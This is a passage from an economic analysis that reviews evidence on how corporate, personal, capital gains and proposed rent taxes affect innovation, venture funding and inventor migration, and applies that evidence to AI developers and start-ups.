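In 2026 many states began to reconsider their exemptions, which gives researchers a chance to learn how much the exemptions matter. Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026) reports that about two dozen of the 38 states with such incentives were considering cutting them back. The Daily Signal's *States Increasingly Pulling Rug Out From Under Big Tech With Tax Break Reversals*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says that more than 10 states had paused or canceled theirs. Ohio's exemption cost more than $1.5 billion in 2025, over ten times the original estimate, and Governor Mike DeWine stopped accepting new applications in May 2026.

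Researchers could compare sites on either side of Ohio's borders, using only those that had secured electricity before the pause. If construction fell in Ohio and rose by the same amount in Indiana and Pennsylvania, the tax would have moved data centers without reducing their number. If total construction across the three states also fell, some projects would have needed the exemption to go ahead. The main difficulty is that public opposition to data centers may have both led to the pause and made companies wary of Ohio.

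That comparison would measure the effect of a sales tax, which raises the marginal rate. To study a rent tax, researchers would need countries that changed their statutory rates while letting companies deduct equipment costs immediately. Such a change alters the average rate but leaves the marginal rate close to zero, so any shift in new projects toward or away from those countries would come mainly from companies choosing different sites.

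The companies' own short lists would be even more useful, because they would show how much a project was expected to earn at the chosen site and at the runner-up. The larger the gap usually was, the further a government could raise its tax on the rent above the rate at the runner-up without losing the project.

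## What corporate and income taxes have done to innovation

If a state raises its corporate tax and companies there file fewer patents, the missing inventions may have been made in another state or not at all. The country loses only the inventions that were never made. American states have changed their taxes hundreds of times since 1940, and economists can use those changes to measure both effects.

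### Lost inventions and moved inventors

*Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues, 2021) followed 1.74 million American inventors who received 2.78 million patents between 1940 and 2000. It compared changes in patenting in states that changed their personal or corporate taxes with changes in patenting elsewhere.

They measure the response as an elasticity with respect to the share of profit a company keeps after tax. The average combined federal and state corporate rate in their data was 46 percent, so a company kept $54 of every $100. Raising the rate by one percentage point reduces the amount kept by 1.9 percent. Their elasticities for a state's patents run from 1.3 to 2.8, so the state would have 2.4 to 5.2 percent fewer patents. The lowest elasticity comes from comparing each state with itself ten years earlier, which allows for slow changes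 in its economy.

Records of individual inventors show how much of this is a real loss rather than relocation. When the corporate tax rose, inventors who worked for companies produced fewer patents, with an elasticity of 0.49, while independent inventors showed no clear response. Inventors were also less likely to live in states with high taxes. Weighting these responses by each group's share of patents gives a total elasticity of 1.08, of which about 0.32 comes from lower output per inventor and 0.76 from inventors living elsewhere. These figures attribute about 70 percent of the effect of state corporate taxes to relocation, although Akcigit and colleagues conclude that relocation explains nearly all of it.

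For personal income taxes the proportions are reversed, with lower output accounting for around 1.5 of the total elasticity of 1.77. The national response to federal personal taxes was close to the state response, but the national response to federal corporate taxes was much smaller, as expected if most of the state effect of corporate taxes comes from people moving between states.

The corporate estimates are less reliable because the researchers knew each state's tax rate but not what each company paid. A state that cuts taxes may also help business in other ways, so Akcigit and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the changes that came from federal tax law, which affects states differently because of their deduction rules. The estimates became slightly larger, but they depend on little variation, since these differences between states are typically less than half a percentage point.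 The data also include only people who patented at least once, so the individual records would omit anyone who never became an inventor because of a tax.

Two further results suggest a smaller effect on AI research today. Inventors have responded less to taxes since 1970 than they did before. They also respond less to personal taxes in places where many others work in the same field, and California is such a place for AI researchers.

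### Tax increases and tax cuts

Economists disagree about whether cutting taxes reverses the harm that raising them does to innovation. In *Do corporate taxes hinder innovation?*, Mukherjee, Singh and Zaldokas (2017) studied listed American companies from 1990 to 2006, when states raised corporate taxes 32 times and cut them 51 times. After an increase of 1.5 percentage points, companies based in the state obtained about 4 percent fewer patents within two years. They also spent less on research and introduced fewer new products. Tax cuts had no clear effect.

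Mukherjee and colleagues report an elasticity of 0.6, which looks much smaller than the state estimates above because they measured it against the tax rate. Measured against the share of profit companies keep, it is about 2.1, well inside the range that Akcigit and colleagues found.

States often change taxes when their economies are changing, and the economic changes alone could affect patents. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore compared companies in neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border. Where the tax had gone up, companies obtained 0.67 fewer patents on average, a 5 percent drop. That average could come from a few companies filing many fewer patents, although HKUST (2017), the researchers' university, describes it as 67 percent of companies filing one fewer.

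The researchers think tax increases and cuts have different effects mainly because a company can lose people faster than it can replace them. More inventors left their employers in the two years after a tax increase, while cuts took much longer to affect staffing. Mukherjee and Zaldokas (2017), in a policy brief with the same title, warn that a government could not quickly reverse the losses by cutting the tax again. A government therefore could not safely try out a tax on AI companies and rely on repeal to restore the lost research. However, inventors who leave can invent for a new employer, so other companies may gain some of what the first company loses.

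Atanassov and Liu (2020), in *Can Corporate Income Tax Cuts Stimulate Innovation?*, found that large, lasting cuts in state corporate income taxes increase innovation. They counted only changes of at least one percentage point that states did not reverse within three years. They also matched each company to the state its annual reports mentioned most, which often wasn't where it had its headquarters. Boeing, for instance, had its headquarters and about 600 employees in Illinois, but more than 81,000 employees in Washington State. Companies affected by a cut obtained 0.63 more patents after three years and 0.79 more after four. Tax increases had a smaller, opposite effect.

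Those gains, 12 and 15 percent of the average company's 5.1 patents, are surprisingly large for an average cut of 1.5 points. After such a cut, a company that had kept $60 of every $100 of profit could keep at most $61.50. Atanassov and Liu argue that a small change can make managers choose an inventive project over a routine one. But only eight states made cuts that qualified, so other events in a few of them could have affected the result. Companies in neighboring states also did worse after a cut, which suggests that part of the gain was drawn away from them.

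The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Many of the cuts that Mukherjee and colleagues counted were small, and states later reversed some of them. When they looked only at tax changes that states never reversed, they found that companies did obtain more patents in the third year after a cut. Companies could not have known at the time which cuts would last, so this result depends partly on hindsight. Still, it fits the idea that investors respond to the tax they expect to pay when a project succeeds, not just to the current rate.

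### Federal taxes and the price of ideas

Studying federal taxes avoids the problem of movement between states. In *Short-Term Tax Cuts, Long-Term Stimulus*, Cloyne, Martinez and colleagues (2022) examined federal tax changes from 1950 to 2019. Congress often cuts taxes because the economy is weak, so the researchers kept only the changes lawmakers made for other reasons. In an October 2025 revision, they estimate that a four-year, 1 percent cut in the corporate rate raises productivity by 0.5 percent after eight years. Research spending and patenting also rise and stay higher for years.

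Their explanation concerns sales of ideas between companies. A company can deduct its own research spending quickly, but it has to deduct the price of a patent it buys over 15 years. Suppose a patent will bring in profits worth $100 million today, before tax, and the interest rate is 5 percent. If the buyer could deduct the price immediately, it would pay up to $100 million at any tax rate below 100 percent, as Brown's proof implies. With the deduction spread over 15 years, it would pay at most about $86 million at a tax rate of 35 percent, or $92 million at 21 percent. A higher tax rate therefore lowers the price inventors can expect for their ideas.

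A rent tax that allowed immediate deductions, or added interest to delayed ones, would remove this effect. If Cloyne and colleagues are right about the cause, their large estimate is a poor guide to the harm a well-designed rent tax would do. The estimate would be highly relevant to a badly designed one, because many AI start-ups hope to sell their technology to a larger company.

Their results also conflict with those of Akcigit and colleagues, who found that personal taxes caused the larger national loss. An earlier version of their paper, Cloyne, Martinez and colleagues (2024), *Taxes, Innovation and Productivity*, found that corporate taxes have lasting effects on innovation and that personal taxes have only short-term ones. Cloyne and colleagues point out that their long-run elasticity for corporate taxes lies within the range for American states. This is only limited support, because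 the state estimates include inventors who moved, so the national figure should be lower. The effects of the two taxes are hard to separate partly because Congress often changes both in the same law, so separate estimates depend on statistical assumptions.

The largest recent change came in 2017, when Congress cut the federal corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent and temporarily let companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. American Experiment's *Research shows that corporate tax cuts boosted investment* summarizes a study in which companies with larger tax cuts increased their investment more. The study predicts that the law will eventually raise the US corporate capital stock by 7.4 percent. This evidence covers buildings and equipment, and research may respond differently. A rent tax would keep the immediate deduction, so it would not simply undo these gains.

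### Why taxes might deter few great inventors

Patent counts give minor improvements and major breakthroughs equal weight. In *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) argue that high taxes on top incomes mostly deter people who would have invented little. They linked patent records to the tax returns of 1.2 million American inventors. Between the ages of 40 and 50, the median inventor earned $114,000 a year, while the top 1 percent earned more than $1.6 million and received 22 percent of all inventors' income. The inventors with the most-cited patents also earned the most.

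Bell and colleagues built a model of career choice to match these facts. People consider becoming inventors only if they have come into contact with invention, for example through family or neighbors. Those who have compare an inventor's income after tax with a fixed salary in another job. If people know their own ability in advance, the number of inventors is proportional to

λ(1 − t)^β

and the total value of their inventions is proportional to

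λ(1 − t)^(β − 1)

Here λ is the share of people who have had contact with invention, t is the tax rate, and β is lower when ability is more concentrated in a few people. Inventors' incomes imply that β is 1.26. A 40 percent tax then reduces the number of inventors by 48 percent but the value of their inventions by only 12.5 percent. Those who leave would have earned little more as inventors than in another job, while the top inventors earn so much that they stay.

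AI start-ups look more like the other case in the model, in which success depends mostly on luck and nobody knows beforehand who will succeed. The tax then deters future stars along with everyone else. Bell and colleagues calculate that a 40 percent tax reduces the value of inventions by 70.5 percent if people don't mind risk, but by only 9.4 percent if they have an ordinary dislike of it.

How much a tax discourages founders depends heavily on their attitude to risk. Suppose a founder has a one-in-ten chance of earning $10 million and will otherwise earn $100,000. Someone who doesn't mind risk values this gamble at its average, $1.09 million. A 40 percent tax on income above $100,000 lowers that average by 36 percent, to $694,000. A founder with the dislike of risk that Bell and colleagues assume would swap the gamble for a safe $158,000 before the tax, or a safe $151,000 after it. The tax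 lowers the gamble's value to this founder by only 5 percent, because the founder pays it only after earning $10 million, when extra money matters much less.

The example works only if the $100,000 is untaxed. A 40 percent tax on both outcomes would make the gamble worth 40 percent less even to the cautious founder. The argument therefore applies better to a rent tax, which falls mainly on large successes, than to an ordinary income tax.

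These figures are predictions from a model. Bell and colleagues did not observe anyone changing careers because of a tax. In the model, if inventors know their own ability, a higher tax drives out the weakest first and raises the average quality of patents. Akcigit and colleagues found that citations fell about as much as patents did, so average quality hardly changed. That fits the version of the model with luck better, although their data cover people who were already inventors.

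The small effect applies to founders, who bear much of the risk personally. Investors who spread their money over many companies behave more as if they were indifferent to risk, so a tax on successes alone could reduce investment much more than it reduces the number of founders.

Bell and colleagues would rather increase children's exposure to invention. In their model, doubling the share of people exposed doubles the value of inventions, because exposure draws in potential stars as well as people of average ability. They estimate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from low-income families invented at the same rate as white men from high-income families. They leave open how a government could increase exposure, and doing so would take decades to affect AI research.

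### Compared with research subsidies

Subsidies seem to increase research at a lower cost than general tax cuts do. Nicholas Bloom, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen estimated in a 2002 study of nine countries that a 10 percent fall in the cost of research raises research spending by about 1 percent at first and almost 10 percent in the long run. Based on the elasticity of 0.49 for inventors who work for companies, the United States would have to cut its federal corporate rate from 21 percent to about 4 percent to get 10 percent more patents. Most of that tax cut would go to companies that do little research. The comparison is rough, since 10 percent more research spending may not produce 10 percent more patents.

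The evidence on subsidies has some of the same weaknesses. Daniel Wilson of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found in 2009 that state tax credits for research attracted research, but nearly all of it came from other states. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, patents fell after states cut research credits, while increases in the credits had no clear effect.

A subsidy can also raise researchers' pay. If the number of qualified people is fixed in the short run, subsidized companies bid against one another for the same staff. Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that much of American government spending on research had gone into higher salaries. By the same reasoning, a tax on AI profits might lower the pay of leading AI researchers more than it reduced research, because they are scarce and very well paid.

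### From ordinary taxes to a rent tax

The table shows how much the predicted effect on innovation depends on the estimate used. Every row is for a new tax that halves the share of profit companies keep, as a 50 percent rent tax would for a company whose profits were almost all rent. The estimate for listed companies comes from Mukherjee and colleagues, and the others come from Akcigit and colleagues.

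| Estimate | Elasticity | Fall in patents if companies keep half as much |
|---|---|---|
| Output per inventor, leaving out moves | 0.32 | 20% |
| Output of inventors who work for companies | 0.49 | 29% |
| State patents, compared over ten years | 1.3 | 59% |
| Patents of listed companies | 2.1 | 77% |
| State patents, compared year by year | 2.8 | 86% |

These figures come from tax changes of a few percentage points and are not forecasts. Mukherjee and colleagues warn against applying their results to much larger changes. The two highest figures are especially doubtful for a national tax, because they include inventors who moved to another state or employer.

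The taxes in these studies also fell on the normal return, which should make them more harmful than a rent tax. The difference is smaller for research, because American companies could deduct research spending immediately during most of the years studied. By Brown's reasoning, the tax should therefore not have reduced that spending. If research fell anyway, some of his conditions for neutrality probably failed, and a rent tax would do similar harm unless its design dealt with those failures.

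Leading AI developers can raise money more easily than the average company. Atanassov and Liu found that taxes had a stronger effect on the quality of patents at companies that struggled to raise funds. According to a Cato Institute summary, a tax reform in China also encouraged innovation partly by easing such difficulties. Anthropic has had little trouble raising money, so the average estimates probably overstate how much a tax would reduce its research. They overstate it further if its projects earn large rents. Neither reason to expect a smaller effect applies to a new company with an untested idea.

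The estimates may even be too low for newcomers. The average company in these studies obtained several patents a year, but an AI start-up may depend on a single success, so a tax without refunds for losses would harm it much more. Investors would also respond more to a rent tax they expected to last than to state taxes that legislatures often reversed.

Patents are a poor measure of AI research because developers keep many of their methods secret and can do more research without filing more patents. A tax could also reduce patenting without reducing research, if companies decided that some patents were no longer worth the legal fees. That can't fully explain the state results, because research spending and new products fell too. But the size of the fall in patents is an uncertain guide to how much a tax would slow AI progress.

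These differences suggest that the tax would have a modest effect on established developers if it gives full relief for costs, but could have a large effect on new companies if it does not. An average across all companies would not show this contrast.

### A closer test

Some countries have a patent box, which taxes profits from patents at a lower rate than other profits. Britain introduced one in 2013, with a rate that fell in stages to 10 percent. Companies usually pay for research years before it earns anything, so a patent box mainly changes the tax on projects that succeed. A rent tax without refunds would do the same, but by raising that tax instead of lowering it.

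Drug companies would be the best companies to study. Like AI developers, they spend heavily on projects that will probably fail, in the hope of a few very large successes. They also register clinical trials before they know the results, so researchers could count the failures as well as the successes. A patent box gives companies a reason to patent things they would have invented anyway, and counting trials instead of patents would avoid that problem.

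Researchers could compare companies that expected to use the British rate with similar companies that did not. They should count the trials each group started worldwide, so that a trial moved to Britain would not look like a new one, and separate start-ups that depend on outside investors from large companies with steady profits. Because tax increases may do more harm than cuts do good, they should also study the Netherlands, which raised the rate in its version of the patent box from 5 to 7 percent in 2018 and to 9 percent in 2021. If start-ups ran more trials when the tax on success fell and fewer when it rose, while large companies ran about the same number, a rent tax on AI would need refunds for new companies much more than for the current leaders.

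## What capital gains taxes do to the funding of start-ups

Founders usually take modest salaries and keep a large part of the company's shares, so they earn most of their money when they sell those shares. The profit on the sale is a capital gain. The United States taxes long-term gains at up to 20 percent, and people with high incomes owe another 3.8 percent on investment income. Early employees often take shares in place of some of their pay. Venture capital funds, which invest other people's money in young companies, also earn their return by selling shares, on the stock market or to a larger company that buys the start-up.

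Share prices depend on expected profits after tax, so a rent tax on a company also lowers the price its shareholders can get for their shares. A founder who sells shares in 2027 bears part of a tax that the company may not pay until 2035.

### Two taxes on one stake

Suppose a start-up needs $10 million and has a one-in-ten chance of bringing in $400 million, but otherwise brings in nothing. The investors are pension funds, which pay no capital gains tax, and they only need to break even on average. To do so, they must receive $100 million from a success, so they ask for a quarter of the company. The table shows what happens to the founder's stake if the company succeeds.

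| Tax on the company (figures in $ million) | Value of the company | Investors' share | Founder's stake | Founder keeps after 20% gains tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 25% | 300 | 240 |
| 50% of rent, with refunds for failures | 200 | 25% | 150 | 120 |
| 50% of rent, no relief for failures | 205 | 49% | 105 | 84 |

With refunds, the government pays half of the cost and the investors still need only a quarter of the shares. The two taxes together take 60 percent of the founder's untaxed $300 million. The rates don't add up to 70 percent because the gains tax falls only on what the rent tax has left:

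1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.2) = 0.6

Without relief for failures, the pension funds still need $100 million from a success, but the company is worth only $205 million, so they ask for nearly half of it. The founder's stake falls by $195 million, the full amount of the rent tax, so the government collects $21 million in gains tax from the founder instead of $60 million. The two taxes now take 72 percent of the $300 million that the stake would have been worth without the rent tax.

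A founder who leaves a $1 million job taxed at 40 percent gives up $600,000 after tax. To keep that much after a 20 percent capital gains tax alone, the founder would need shares worth $750,000. With a 50 percent rent tax as well, the shares would have to be worth $1.5 million before either tax, even for a founder who doesn't mind the risk.

Founders can delay the gains tax by holding on to their shares. Poterba, in *Venture Capital and Capital Gains Taxation*, calculated what this delay is worth. If shares grow at a rate g for T years and the owner then pays tax at rate t, the result is the same as a yearly tax on the growth at a rate of

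1 − ln[t + (1 − t)e^(gT)] / (gT)

At the 28 percent rate of the late 1980s, the tax on shares sold after 20 years of 10 percent annual growth was equivalent to a 13.9 percent tax on each year's gain. This comparison is useful for an investor choosing between shares and bonds. But founders who paid nothing for their shares lose the same fraction of the price whenever they sell. Founders who never sell pay no gains tax, and their heirs owe none on the growth up to the founder's death. Keeping the shares doesn't avoid the rent tax, because the company pays it whether or not anyone sells.

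### Whose decisions the tax changes

After Congress cut the capital gains tax in 1978 and 1981, new commitments to American venture capital rose from an average of $380 million a year in 1976 to 1978 to $3.93 billion a year in 1982 to 1984, in 1987 dollars. Poterba found in 1989 that little of the money came from people who paid the tax, although many people credited the tax cuts for the growth. Individuals supplied 12 percent of the new money for independent venture funds in 1987, down from 32 percent in 1978. Pension funds and nonprofit institutions, which are exempt from the tax, supplied 49 percent. The rest came from companies and foreign investors, who don't pay the individual gains tax either.

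The Labor Department also relaxed a rule in 1978 that had discouraged pension funds from investing in risky start-ups. Poterba estimated that if individuals' investment in venture funds had stayed at its 1977 level, the venture industry would have been only 12 percent smaller in 1987. The tax seemed more likely to affect the demand for funding, by changing people's willingness to leave a salaried job and start a company. But the economist Henry Aaron suggested to Poterba that the tax was the reason individuals supplied so little.

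*What Drives Venture Capital Fundraising?* (Gompers, Lerner and colleagues, 1998) compared taxable investors with exempt ones to test whether capital gains taxes reduce venture funding by discouraging investors. If they did, only the taxable investors should have responded to the tax, but both groups seemed equally sensitive to it. Gompers and colleagues concluded that lower gains taxes lead more workers to become entrepreneurs, which gives every investor more companies to fund. The tax's effect on fund managers could also explain the result, because managers often receive 20 percent of a fund's profits and owe tax on that share even when the fund's investors are exempt.

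A rent tax would affect investors that a gains tax doesn't, such as pension funds. A pension fund pays no tax when it sells shares, but it can't recover the tax the company has already paid. In the table, a gains tax alone leaves the pension funds' terms unchanged, while the rent tax without refunds nearly doubles the share they demand. Evidence that gains taxes hardly affect the supply of venture money is therefore no reason to expect a rent tax to have as little effect.

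### Work after the investment

Venture investors also recruit managers, find customers and give advice, and a contract can't easily specify how hard they should work at this. *Start-ups, Venture Capitalists and the Capital Gains Tax* (Keuschnigg and Nielsen, 2004) models a company whose success depends on effort from both the founder and the investor that nobody can verify.

Suppose an investor owns 40 percent of a company. Advice that takes $1 worth of the investor's effort is worth giving only if it adds at least $2.50 to the company's value, because the founder receives the other 60 percent. A 20 percent gains tax raises that threshold to about $3.13, and adding a 50 percent rent tax raises it to $6.25. Refunding the company's monetary costs doesn't lower the threshold, because the investor's effort is unrecorded and can't be deducted.

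The 2002 version of *Start-ups, Venture Capitalists, and the Capital Gains Tax* finds that even a small gains tax causes a substantial loss. Investors already give start-ups too little help before any tax, so the help that the tax prevents would have been clearly worthwhile. Ordinarily, a very small tax does almost no harm because it stops only activity that was barely worthwhile. The paper also finds that once the tax exists, limits on loss relief can improve quality. This is probably because relief makes failure less costly, which weakens the incentive to avoid it. A government designing a rent tax would then face a trade-off, because refunds encourage people to start risky companies but may lead them to work less hard at saving them.

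Some evidence suggests that capital gains taxes affect investors' effort. Dimitrova and Eswar (2023), in *Capital Gains Tax, Venture Capital, and Innovation in Start-Ups*, studied state tax changes that took effect at different times. When a venture firm's capital gains tax rose, the firm invested less in its start-ups, and they produced fewer and weaker patents. Start-ups backed by the same firm also exchanged fewer innovations, which Dimitrova and Eswar attribute to less effort by the firm. Start-ups are often in the same state as their investors, so some of the effect may come from founders who faced the same tax increase.

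### The exclusion for small business stock

Since 1993 the United States has excluded from tax part or all of the gain on qualified small business stock, meaning shares that an investor buys directly from a small company and holds for at least five years. The exclusion began at half of the gain and became almost worthless once Congress cut the general gains tax to 15 percent. Congress then raised it to 75 percent in 2009 and to the whole gain for shares bought after September 27, 2010. Companies in fields such as health, finance and consulting don't qualify, so researchers can use them as a comparison group, much as in an experiment.

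*Capital gains taxation and funding for start-ups* (Edwards and Todtenhaupt, 2020) found that the full exclusion increased the money raised in each funding round by about 12 percent. Investors kept about a third of the tax benefit, so most of it probably reached the companies through better terms. The exclusion let a taxable investor keep all of a $100 gain instead of about $85, which implies that the elasticity of funding with respect to the share of gains kept is roughly 0.7. In a 2018 draft, Edwards and Todtenhaupt found the effect only in start-ups with more than one founder. They suggest that a sole founder is less likely to know about the exclusion or to manage its paperwork.

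Larger rounds don't necessarily mean more companies. But *Quantifying the 100% Exclusion of Capital Gains on Small Business Stock* (Abdulrauf, Auten and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Chen and Farre-Mensa, who found that more companies started in eligible industries after 2010 and that these companies could more easily raise a first round of venture capital. A weakness of both studies is that software companies can qualify for the exclusion, and software did very well in the 2010s for reasons unrelated to tax.

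*Tax Incentives and Venture Capital Risk-Taking*, by Campello and Junqueira, compares venture funds with angel investors, wealthy individuals who back start-ups with their own money. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Capital Gains Taxation and Investor Risk-Taking* (2026), the data cover 39,000 investors and 35,000 companies from 2004 to 2022. In industries eligible for the tax break, venture funds became 81 percent more likely after 2009 to back companies that had nothing yet to sell. Their tax-favored investments failed completely 71 percent more often than their other investments. Qualifying companies that reached a sale or public offering had more than twice the valuations of others and were nearly four times as likely to be worth over $1 billion.

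Angel investors could claim the same tax break but showed none of these changes. A software boom would probably have affected them too, so their behavior suggests that the tax break caused the changes at venture funds. Fund managers share in the profits of a success while other people bear most of the losses, so they have a strong reason to make riskier investments when the government stops taxing the gains. A rent tax would reduce those gains, which might push the same managers toward safer companies.

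Bock and Watzinger (2017) studied 76,852 funding rounds in 32 countries and found that higher capital gains taxes were associated with fewer start-ups financed but a higher chance that each would succeed. Investors facing a high tax seem to choose more carefully. But if Campello and Junqueira are right, some of the long shots these investors reject would have become very large companies, so a higher success rate is poor evidence that the tax did no harm.

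### Why investors ignore some subsidies

Many American states subsidize angel investors in another way, with an income tax credit worth about a third of their investment, whether or not the company succeeds. *Investor Tax Credits and Entrepreneurship* (Denes, Howell and colleagues, 2022) studied these programs in 31 states between 1988 and 2018. The credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18 percent but had no detectable effect on the number of new high-tech companies or jobs. The estimated change in young high-tech companies was −0.3 percent, and the study would probably have detected an increase as small as 1.9 percent.

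Total early-stage investment did not change, so much of the money seems to have replaced other funding. Some investors were also subsidized to fund companies that they or their relatives helped run. In 35 percent of the companies that benefited, at least one investor was an executive or an executive's relative, compared with 8 percent of angel-backed companies on AngelList, a fundraising website.

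Denes and colleagues also surveyed 1,411 angel investors. Among the most experienced, 71 percent rated the credits "not at all important." One respondent said, "I'm more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss."

These investors might care much more about a rent tax than about a credit. Suppose an investment of $100,000 has a one-in-ten chance of returning $1.5 million. A 34 percent credit is worth $34,000 to the investor, while a 50 percent tax on the gain, with no relief for failure, costs $70,000 on average. If success would return $10 million, the credit is still worth $34,000, but the tax costs $495,000 on average. The survey also poses a problem for supporters of Brown's tax, because a government that pays half of the costs is offering something very like a large credit. Investors who ignore credits may give that payment little weight when they decide whether to invest for half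 of the winnings.

### The 2025 enlargement

Congress made the small business stock exclusion more generous in July 2025. According to a summary by the Senate Finance Committee, investors who buy qualifying shares after July 4, 2025 can exclude half of their gain from tax after three years, three quarters after four, and all of it after five. The limit per company rose from $10 million to $15 million, or ten times what the investor paid for the shares if that is more. Companies can now issue qualifying shares until their assets reach $75 million, up from $50 million.

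The limit applies to a company's assets, which can be much smaller than its market value or the money it has raised. McDermott's *OBBBA brings changes to Section 1202 capital gains exclusion* gives the example of a robotics company that raises $60 million and spends $40 million of it on research. Its assets fall to $20 million, so it can raise another $55 million without losing its status. An AI start-up that spends its money quickly on researchers and rented computing could keep qualifying through several funding rounds. Bloomberg Law's *Expanded Tax Break in GOP Law Has Startups Talking Restructuring* (2026) reports that entrepreneurs are considering reorganizing their companies to benefit from the new rules.

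The exclusion is expensive. In *Quite the Skewed Business Subsidy*, written for the Tax Foundation, Shilov cites official estimates that it would cost $44.5 billion over ten years under the old rules and that the enlargement would add $17.2 billion. Shilov would rather let companies deduct more of their investment immediately, because the exclusion favors some industries and rewards investors for holding shares longer than they otherwise would. Abdulrauf and colleagues find that people with average incomes above $1 million received nearly 75 percent of the excluded gains from 2012 to 2022. Any tax break for start-up gains will be somewhat concentrated, because so few start-ups produce large gains.

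The exclusion would do little to protect a successful founder from a rent tax. In the last row of the table, a founder who paid almost nothing for a $105 million stake could exclude $15 million of the gain and save $3 million in tax. Even abolishing the capital gains tax would compensate the founder for a rent tax of no more than 20 percent with full refunds.

### Leading developers and newcomers

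Capital gains taxes probably have little effect on how much money the leading AI developers can raise. Technology companies, foreign government funds, lenders and stock market investors provide most of that money, and many of them don't pay the individual capital gains tax. The developers are also far too large to issue small business stock, although people who bought qualifying shares when a company was small can still claim the exclusion.

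A rent tax would lower the price nearly all of these shareholders would pay, but the leading companies could still raise a great deal. If the whole gap of nearly $1.5 trillion between Anthropic's market value and the money invested in it were rent, and investors were certain the government would take half, the company would be worth about $1 trillion instead of $1.75 trillion. To raise the same $91.6 billion from the public, it would have had to sell about 9 percent of itself instead of 5 percent. That would have been costly for existing shareholders but wouldn't have stopped the sale.

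A newcomer has less room to give up shares. Under a rent tax without refunds, the founder in the table already has to give up almost half of the company in a single round, and most start-ups need several. Many founders also hope to sell their company to a larger one. Keuschnigg and Nielsen argue that taxes on mature companies' shareholders also have important effects on start-ups. Even a tax that applied only to very large profits would reduce the reward for the rare newcomer that grew large enough to displace a leader. If fewer challengers appeared, the leaders might earn more rent before tax.

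### Two tests

Researchers could use the 2025 law to test whether capital gains taxes affect newcomers. They could compare AI start-ups with assets between $50 million and $75 million, which can now issue qualifying shares, with start-ups just above the new limit. They should record how many companies survive and release competitive products, as well as how much money they raise. Companies can stay under the limit by spending money before they raise more, so researchers would need to group them by their assets before the law passed. Investors can't use the new rules on a sale until July 2028, but their funding decisions should already reflect the tax they expect to pay.

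The effect of a rent tax on tax-exempt investors needs a different test. In 2017 Congress cut the corporate tax rate sharply but did not change the main rates on long-term capital gains. The cut was worth more to some industries than to others, so it should have raised the price of start-ups most where the likely buyers gained most. If pension funds and university endowments then put more money into venture funds that specialized in those start-ups, taxes on large companies' profits do affect start-ups through the value of their shares. Researchers would have to allow for the extra cash the tax cut gave buyers, which could have raised prices temporarily even if expectations of future profits had not changed.

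## Whether inventors and founders move to escape taxes

California taxes capital gains at up to 13.3 percent, while Florida, Texas and Nevada have no state income tax, so a founder with a $100 million gain could save as much as $13.3 million by moving before selling shares. A rent tax gives shareholders no such reason to move, because the company owes the same amount wherever they live. Moving can reduce taxes on personal income or wealth, which a government might use instead of a rent tax or alongside it.

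### Star inventors between countries

Celebrities who leave high-tax countries are a poor guide to what most people do, and simple comparisons between countries are little better, because countries differ in more than their taxes. Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2020), in *Taxation and migration*, found that countries with high top tax rates have, if anything, more highly paid foreigners than countries with low ones. Belgium, for example, attracts more of them than Bulgaria despite much higher taxes, because it has other advantages.

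To separate taxes from those advantages, Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, used patents to follow where inventors lived in eight rich countries from 1977 to 2000. They ranked inventors by how often later patents cited their work. Inventors in the top 1 percent averaged 1,019 citations, while the median inventor had 11. A change in the top tax rate directly affects this top group, but inventors ranked somewhat lower often earn too little to pay that rate. Better universities or a booming economy should attract both groups, so if their moves differ after a tax change, the tax is probably the reason.

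When the share of income that stars kept rose by 1%, the number living in their home country rose by about 0.03%, while the number of foreign stars rose by about 1%. Kleven and colleagues explain that much of this gap is arithmetic, because most countries have few foreigners, so a small change in their number is a large percentage.

Suppose a country has 1,000 top inventors, 950 of them citizens and 50 foreigners. It raises its top tax rate from 50 to 55 percent, so the inventors keep 10 percent less of each extra dollar they earn. The number of citizens falls by 0.3 percent, or about three people, and the number of foreigners falls by 10 percent, or five people. The country loses only about eight top inventors, even though the foreigners' elasticity is more than 30 times the citizens'.

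Even those eight may not have moved away, because the number of residents also falls when fewer people arrive. If ten foreigners usually arrive each year and ten leave, the number falls by five when only five arrive, just as it does when fifteen leave. An elasticity of the number of residents therefore doesn't show what share of residents moved.

The loss is larger in a country with many immigrant inventors. Akcigit and colleagues cite an estimate that immigrants make up about a quarter of American workers in innovation and entrepreneurship. If 250 of the 1,000 inventors were foreigners and everyone responded as in the study, the country would lose about 27 inventors after the same tax increase.

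Denmark provides a clearer test, because it cut taxes only for some people. From 1991, foreigners with earnings in about the top 1 percent could pay a flat 30 percent for up to three years, instead of the ordinary top rate of 68 percent. The number of foreigners above the earnings threshold more than doubled relative to the number just below it, an elasticity of about 1.6. Danes who had lived abroad for three years could return on the same terms, but very few did.

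Much of the Danish increase came from football. The number of eligible foreigners rose more than fivefold in sports and entertainment and less than twofold in other industries. Kleven and colleagues also warn that people can leave a small country more easily than a large one. But taxes may affect migration to the United States more than its size suggests. After Congress sharply cut the top income tax rate in 1986, the number of foreign star inventors there grew by an estimated 3% or more for each 1% increase in the share of income they could keep after tax. The American technology industry was also growing quickly, which could account for part of that increase.

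### Star scientists between American states

People can move between US states without a visa. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, Moretti and Wilson (2017) tracked scientists in the top 5 percent by number of patents from 1976 to 2010 and compared moves between each pair of states with changes in the two states' taxes. The elasticity of migration was 1.8 for personal income taxes and 1.9 for corporate taxes.

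These elasticities describe the flow of people between states, so they can't be compared directly with those for the number of inventors in a country. When a tax cut raises after-tax income in a state by 1 percent, the net flow of scientists into it rises by 1.8 percent. The number living there grows by about 0.4 percent a year, or about 4 percent over ten years if no other state responds. New York cut its top rate from 7.5 to 6.85 percent in 2006. Moretti and Wilson estimate that this brought in about three more star scientists a year, or 30 over a decade, an increase of 2.6 percent.

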